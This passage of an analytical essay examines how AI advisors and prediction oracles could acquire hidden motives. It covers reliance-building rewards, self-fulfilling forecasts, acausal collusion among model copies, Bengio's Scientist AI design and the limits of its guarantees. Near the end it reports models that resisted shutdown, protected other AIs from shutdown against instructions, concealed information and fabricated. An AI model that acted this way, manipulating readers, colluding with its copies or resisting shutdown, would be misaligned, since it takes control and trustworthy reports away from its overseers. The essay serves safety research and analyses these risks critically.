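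With episodic reward, the advisor's reward stops at the end of the session, so it gains nothing if the person keeps relying on it in later sessions. Wiping the advisor's memory between sessions is a weaker safeguard, because the advisor still has an incentive to build reliance if training adds up ratings across sessions.

### Comply or ignore

In Oberman's model, people either do what the message recommends or act as though they had never read it. The model leaves out people who use the advice to form a different plan. A driver told to turn left may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The hospital's managers might reject plan A but borrow its handover times for a plan of their own. Using advice this way is one of the main reasons to consult an advisor, so the model fits turn-by-turn directions better than staffing plans. Oberman shows that people who can reason from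 the messages can secure at least as much as those who can't, so the upper limits on the loss still hold. It is an open question whether their position worsens steadily as reliance grows.

The model also makes reliance depend on how strongly a message cultivates it, not on whether the advice is good, so bad advice doesn't reduce reliance. When the advisor chooses between answering and cultivating reliance, helpful answers don't build reliance either, although Oberman's own example is a driver who stops checking directions because they are usually right. An advisor could build that kind of reliance without an incentive to, and short episodes wouldn't prevent it.

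The example also depends on how quickly reliance fades. If it fades by about 5% per round, an advisor with a discount factor of 0.95 no longer gains from cultivating it. At 10%, no advisor does, however patient.

Finally, the model treats people's unaided ability as fixed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but afterwards they did significantly worse without it and gave up more often. Oberman acknowledges that neither a cap nor a reset addresses this kind of loss. If a hospital withdrew its advisor after five years, its managers might no longer know how to draw up a rota.

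### Does reliance grow with use?

Most research on AI-assisted decisions covers only single sessions, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). People can follow advice quite readily from the start. In a British trial with 2,302 participants (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025), 75% of those who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes reported following its advice. This figure is a share of people, not of all advice given, but it suggests that real users' compliance may begin well above the zero in Oberman's example.

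The best test of how reliance changes over repeated sessions is a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. The warmer versions raised reliance by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale that covered acting on the advice and wanting to discuss problems between sessions. They were also more engaging, but this advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 over 20 sessions. Participants never found them more helpful overall.

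This counts against the assumption that approval rises with reliance. About 23% of participants became more distressed at parting from the AI while liking it less. If developers had scored these models on helpfulness, the extra reliance would have raised their scores little or not at all. But the warmer versions also made people more eager to seek AI companionship in future, so a developer who rewarded repeat visits could still have rewarded dependence.

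*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year and found a similar split. Their self-assessed dependence rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, while their positive and negative feelings about AI both weakened. The sample was small and had no comparison group, and even the later average is near the bottom of the scale.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 people. It measured, on a seven-point scale, how inclined people were to ask the AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller with a flattering AI than with a neutral one. This difference appeared early and then leveled off.

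Reliance can also fall. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions with an AI advisor whose advice was always sound. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice over time, apparently because weighing each recommendation against their own judgement was tiring. The decline was smaller when the advisor sometimes gave no advice. Experienced hospital managers may be more like these self-described experts than like people seeking comfort from a chatbot.

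Reliance seems to grow modestly for some people and some kinds of advice, but the evidence doesn't show it steadily increasing until people follow all advice. None of these studies trained an advisor on rewards summed over many sessions, so they provide little evidence about how far such an advisor could increase reliance.

### Remembering and planning across sessions

Short episodes can discourage advice that takes time to help. The hospital's best move in January may be a small trial that will make June's plan much better. If each month is a separate episode, June's score gives the advisor no reason to suggest the trial. The evaluator can give January's proposal credit for what the hospital will learn, but only if she recognises its value in advance. A cap also has a drawback, because it limits good influence along with bad.

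The hospital can decide what the advisor remembers separately from what it is rewarded for. It can let the advisor read notes on past rotas and staff complaints while training it only on each month's score. The managers, not the advisor, should keep these notes, so that a slanted message from one month isn't treated as fact the next.

An advisor's memory seems to matter little in short personal conversations. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues noticed when the model remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the model without memory, but they found it no more helpful. Memory matters more to a hospital, because an advisor with no record of last winter's failed rota may well propose it again.

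## What the trained model may still want

Separating the reward from adoption, keeping results out of training and ending each episode early all change what the reward encourages, but they don't determine what the trained model will try to bring about. An advisor may have no incentive to persuade people during training and still come out of it with a motive to do so. A motive here means a steady tendency to steer towards some result, whether or not the model feels anything.

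An advisor can still want people to adopt its plans even when its training doesn't reward adoption. Suppose the farmer's irrigation advisor started as a chatbot that developers rewarded for pleasing users, and it leaves the chance of rain out of 40% of its messages. The developers now train it on the table of actions and weather. For any given recommendation, the reward doesn't depend on the wording, so on average training doesn't push the wording in any direction, for the same reason that distorted scores had no average effect under decoupled approval. The recommendations improve, but the advisor still leaves out the chance of rain about 40% of the time, unless learning to recommend better also happens to change its wording.

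### Goals that fit the same record

Training can also produce new motives, because it rewards outputs, and different goals can lead to the same outputs on every training example. Suppose the hospital trains an advisor to forecast the success of old staffing plans, whose results are already on file. The hospital then asks for a forecast for a new plan and publishes it. With no forecast, the new plan has a 0.4 chance of success. With a published forecast *r*, the staff react as in the earlier example, and the chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8*r*.

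| What the advisor has learned to do | Its forecast for the new plan |
|---|---|
| Estimate the chance, ignoring any effect of the forecast | 0.4 |
| Report a figure that will still be right after publication | 0.5 |
| Get the best score for this forecast | 0 or 1 |
| Get the best total score over all its forecasts | Whatever brings easier questions later |

All four rules give the same forecasts for the old plans, because a forecast can't change a result that is already on file, so more old records wouldn't help the hospital tell which rule its advisor had learned.

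Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every effect of its answer when choosing what to say, and "consequence-aware" if it takes those effects into account. Only the first rule in the table is consequence-blind. The second is consequence-aware but harmless, though a consequence-aware advisor could just as well have learned the third or fourth.

A counterfactual oracle isn't necessarily consequence-blind. "Counterfactual" describes the world the answer is about, while "consequence-blind" describes how the oracle chooses the answer. Someone who says whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight is talking about a fictional world, but may pick the answer that will impress their friends. Similarly, an oracle could forecast a world where nobody reads its answer, but skew the forecast to influence the people who usually do read it. Erasure penalizes skewing that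 makes a scored forecast less accurate, so this motive would most easily affect choices that don't change the forecast's accuracy.

Rubi and Johannes describe two ways to build a counterfactual oracle. Developers can let the system know that people read its answers but train it to describe a world in which they don't, or they can build a system that doesn't know it has readers. They think the second would be safer but much harder to build, because a model might work out the truth from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". A commenter objected to impairing what an AI knows, arguing that such a design is likely to be broken.

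An oracle that isn't myopic could have any of several goals. It might try to maximize its total accuracy, in which case it benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, or to minimize its total inaccuracy, in which case it benefits from people asking as little as possible. Both goals fit the training record, though they would lead the oracle to push the world in opposite directions. An oracle could also aim to be right in hindsight. It would then forecast normally and help its forecast come true if it ever got the chance.

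Even a myopic oracle may cooperate with its own copies if it reasons acausally, counting what its answer reveals about the choices of similar systems as well as what the answer causes. The hospital advisor's flattering plans lower its score by 1 point in the month it submits them and raise it by half a point in every later month. Suppose each month is a separate episode and the effects add up. If every month's copy flatters the evaluator, June's copy gains from the five earlier months and scores 9 + 5 × 0.5 = 11.5, compared with 10 if none does. A copy that reasons causally treats the earlier months as fixed and earns a point more by being honest, but one that reasons acausally may flatter because it treats its own choice as a sign of what the others chose.

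Rubi and Johannes reach different conclusions about what training produces by default:

- An oracle blind to both kinds of influence would be ideal, but it is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely.
- Myopia is a plausible default. When a commenter said that oracles would obviously be myopic, one of the two agreed that it was more likely than not, but said that no gradient pushes towards it and nobody can yet guarantee it or test for it.
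- They hope that causal reasoning is the default. A clever acausal oracle would behave identically on the training examples.

One argument for expecting honest forecasts is that they are simpler to produce. To find the best-scoring forecast, a model must first estimate the probabilities and then calculate what to report. On historical data the extra calculation never changes the answer, so training may well settle on the simpler habit of reporting the estimate. This argument gives little reason to expect honesty from a model that already has other habits from earlier training.

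### Does gradient descent favour the current episode?

The comments on Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* include a long argument about whether ordinary training makes models myopic. A commenter called Ofer began with an extreme learning rule that leaves the model unchanged after a successful episode and replaces every parameter with a random number after a failed one. After a very long time, the surviving model is likely to be one that keeps succeeding, possibly because it uses each episode to make the next one easier. So the rule can favour planning across episodes even though each update depends only on the result of the current episode.

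Dai replied that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, finds small changes to the parameters that would reduce the error in the current episode. A model that gives up accuracy now to gain accuracy later has a larger current error, so gradient descent moves the parameters away from such a model. Dai thought that a farsighted model would probably have parameters controlling how far ahead it looks, and that gradient descent would keep adjusting them until the model was fully myopic. Ofer came to agree that the argument didn't apply to common training methods, though it might still apply to evolutionary ones. Another participant said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best reward per episode.

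Evan, another commenter, was less confident because farsighted agents might be easier to find through training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to value later steps within an episode. If its actions can also affect the next episode, the natural generalization is to keep valuing what happens after the current one ends. Dai answered that an oracle trained to give a single answer per episode may have no later steps to value.

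The flattering January plan shows how both sides could be right. It loses 1 point at once and gains 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 points later. A model that gives later points a weight of *w* submits that plan whenever 5.5*w* is greater than 1, or when *w* is above about 0.18. Training on monthly scores penalizes this choice and pushes *w* down, as Dai expected. But once *w* is below 0.18, the model rarely flatters, so training has little left to correct. A weight of 0.15 could persist unnoticed until the model had a chance to give up 1 point now for 7 later.

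The simulations by Krueger and colleagues give each side some support, since ordinary training almost never produced farsighted agents but Q-learning sometimes did. I find Dai's argument convincing for behaviour that comes up during training, but much less reassuring about rare opportunities with unusually large payoffs.

Perfect myopia might not be enough either. One participant imagined an oracle that cares only about the current episode and arranges for many copies of itself to run with the right answer already stored in them. Since the oracle can't tell which copy it is, this raises the chance that it is one that has the answer. Dai concluded that developers need a model that minimizes its error as if it couldn't affect the correct answer, which is "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

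### The Scientist AI predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, hopes to train a system that never acquires such motives. Bengio and colleagues call the design Scientist AI. Its main part is a predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns a probability that the statement is true. The hospital might ask it how likely sick leave is to fall within six months if the managers adopt plan A.

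The predictor is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior. Computing that posterior means starting with a prior, which gives every possible causal explanation of the world some probability and favours short ones, and then updating those probabilities on a fixed set of data. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out that a randomly initialized network is too incoherent to pursue goals, and that the ideal posterior has no preferences about what happens. The danger is that the network picks up a goal during training, as it moves from one towards the other.

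The training text is one likely source of any goals the model still has. Ordinary language models learn to continue what people have written, and people write to persuade, flatter and protect themselves. Bengio and colleagues would therefore label every record before training. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would count as facts. Everything else, including a hospital's success story, would be labeled as something a particular source said at a particular time.

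Whenever a record contains a claim, the predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true, as part of explaining why someone made it. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. The predictor would learn more about the people making those statements without having to agree with them. The hospital would phrase its question in the form reserved for facts, to get the predictor's own estimate instead of what a person would say.

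Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data are things people said, so the predictor might never learn what the factual form means in a subject like hospital management. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact can explain many people's statements, so representing the fact helps a predictor explain its data efficiently. They treat this as a premise that needs testing, and they specify what the labelling must achieve but don't give a finished procedure. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded before the paper came out, Bengio said that if the predictor failed to generalize, its answers would be uncertain. If he is right, that would be a fairly safe way to fail.

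### Swapping the futures

Consequence invariance keeps the effects of a predictor's answers out of its training. The paper by Bengio and colleagues defines this formally by swapping possible futures that share the same past and are equally likely under the prior. Training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. Rewarding predictors for bringing about one of those futures would break this rule, because the swap would change the reward.

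The paper's example is a point that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to a published forecast. The set-up is symmetric about 0, so a predictor that obeys the symmetry and nudges the point right at −3 must nudge it left equally hard at +3. It therefore can't drive the point to +5 from every starting position, since that would take a rightward push at both places. It can still drive the point to 0, which is its own mirror image. The rule's protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper doesn't analyse.

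The rule applies to the training process, but it can't apply to every predictor that process produces along the way, because a half-trained network makes lopsided mistakes. So consequence invariance describes the incentives in training, and Bengio and colleagues need a further argument to show that the trained predictor is unlikely to have a dangerous motive.

### Ten thousand coordinated mistakes

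That argument starts from the idea that serious harm takes many mistakes in the same direction. Suppose the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need 100 bad replies for each of them, so the predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000. If 1% of predictors with a given training error made any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made them all would be

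0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

No training signal points to this tiny group of predictors, so training could only reach it by accident. The argument doesn't depend on why a predictor makes the mistakes, because a scheming predictor has to produce the same pattern of wrong answers as a faulty one.

That number is so small almost entirely because the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. Mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that doesn't recognize one kind of flattery as harmful could wrongly approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors have this flaw, the share is 1%. Bengio and colleagues call their calculation illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training error.

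The theorem's limit is *C* × *R*, where *C* is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors and *R* is the largest such share before training. If such a *C* exists, the proof is simple algebra. The strength of the limit then depends on how large *C* and *R* are, and nobody can compute either directly.

Researchers could show that a proposed value of *R* is too low by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training errors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that *R* is small. The paper also gives a fallback argument for readers who doubt that *C* is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and using it is safe if decisions based on the posterior are safe. This argument doesn't cover the imperfect predictor that a hospital would actually have.

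Even if *C* and *R* are small, the guarantee covers only harm from the predictor's own hidden goals. It doesn't cover misuse by people, interactions between several predictors, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, a predictor with no goals of its own could still be wrong about how plan A would affect morale.

The advisor could also leave something out. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that people can trust such a predictor when it expresses high confidence, and that it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.) The predictor can answer questions about anything it can put into words, but some of what it has learned may have no verbal form. An advisor that omits a risk by accident can mislead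 the managers as badly as one that hides it on purpose.

### From predictor to agent

The predictor only answers questions, so something else has to come up with plans and choose the questions. Bengio and colleagues leave this to a scaffold, ordinary program code that people can audit. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the predictor estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

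The scaffold also handles forecasts that change their own outcome. It estimates what would happen if the system published a particular figure, and searches for one that would still be right after publication. When several would be, it chooses between them by written rules, so whoever writes the rules makes the choice instead of the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues add that getting accurate answers to these "what if" questions remains an open problem.

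Such a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. As Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours, a program can use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely, then choose an action based on those estimates. But a hard search for the best option also finds the predictor's largest overestimates, even when no part of the system is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose 1,000 staffing plans are all worth 5, and the predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 8.2 on average, but it will still be worth 5.

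Bengio recognizes a more serious version of this problem, in which an agent trained separately from the safety check learns to find harmful actions that the check wrongly approves. He proposes training the agent and the check as one network and keeping the agent from exploiting cases where the check is uncertain. He said in the interview that similar mathematics gives this agent the same kind of guarantee, but the published theorem doesn't cover this agent. The paper also warns that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure the design removes.

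### Can LawZero build it in time?

The paper reports no experiments, but Bengio described two kinds that LawZero planned. In the first, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training an existing model with the new objective and relabelled data, and track whether deception falls without a loss of ability. The second approach is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee, because the model doesn't start from random parameters. LawZero had already found that most open models did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training of any kind, which Bengio took as a sign that they had overfitted the tests. That makes it hard to measure how much ability a model loses because of the new objective.

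*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique written before the paper, argues that the method falls short in practice and in theory, and that even if it succeeded, it would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The second criticism is persuasive once somebody builds an agent from the predictor. Wiblin, who hosted the interview, reports another common doubt, which is that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match.

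In reply, Bengio proposes starting with a rough predictor, which could check the actions of existing agents long before anyone trains a full-scale version, though it wouldn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. He expects the full version to cost about as much as an ordinary model, because it can use the same kinds of network, and thinks it might reason better. But he said LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, and a full-scale model would need billions.

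Wiblin also raised the argument for patching current systems instead, which is that cutting the risk of disaster from 50% to 10% would be worth four times as much as cutting it from 10% to zero. Bengio answered that people should do both. That is reasonable as long as the new approach takes only a small share of the money and researchers, and he was asking for a fraction of what the companies spend.

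### Habits that outlast their rewards

Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 give more direct evidence on whether old habits survive a change of reward. In Hudson's simulation, the closest test, removing the reward for steering removed an established habit less completely than joint scoring did. MONA removed an established trick in the camera game, but the approval scores there favoured the intended behaviour, so the agent lost reward if it kept the old habit. An advisor whose reward doesn't depend on its wording has no such pressure to change.

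Habits can also spread to new tasks, as the prosecutors' fabrications did in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. And models sometimes conceal things even when they have nothing to gain, as Gemma did with its inside tip, though that experiment doesn't show which part of Gemma's training was responsible.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours about models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. It is hard to see how this would have earned them reward, so he suspects they learned it by imitating people, who protect others like themselves. His paper also cites work by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which some leading models resisted shutdown when they had a task to finish. Language models usually go through both imitation and reward training, so it is hard to tell which of the two produced behaviour like this.

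None of these experiments directly tests a language-model advisor rewarded only for the quality of its plans. A direct test would start with two copies of a model and train one of them to favour plan B. The researchers would then train both copies on scores from an evaluator who sees the plans but never the messages to the managers. If the copy trained to favour plan B kept slanting its messages towards that plan, its motive would have persisted after the incentive was gone. Repeating the test with a penalty for omissions would show how much pressure it takes to remove the habit. A final round with unfamiliar plans would show whether the habit was gone or the model had only learned when to hide it.
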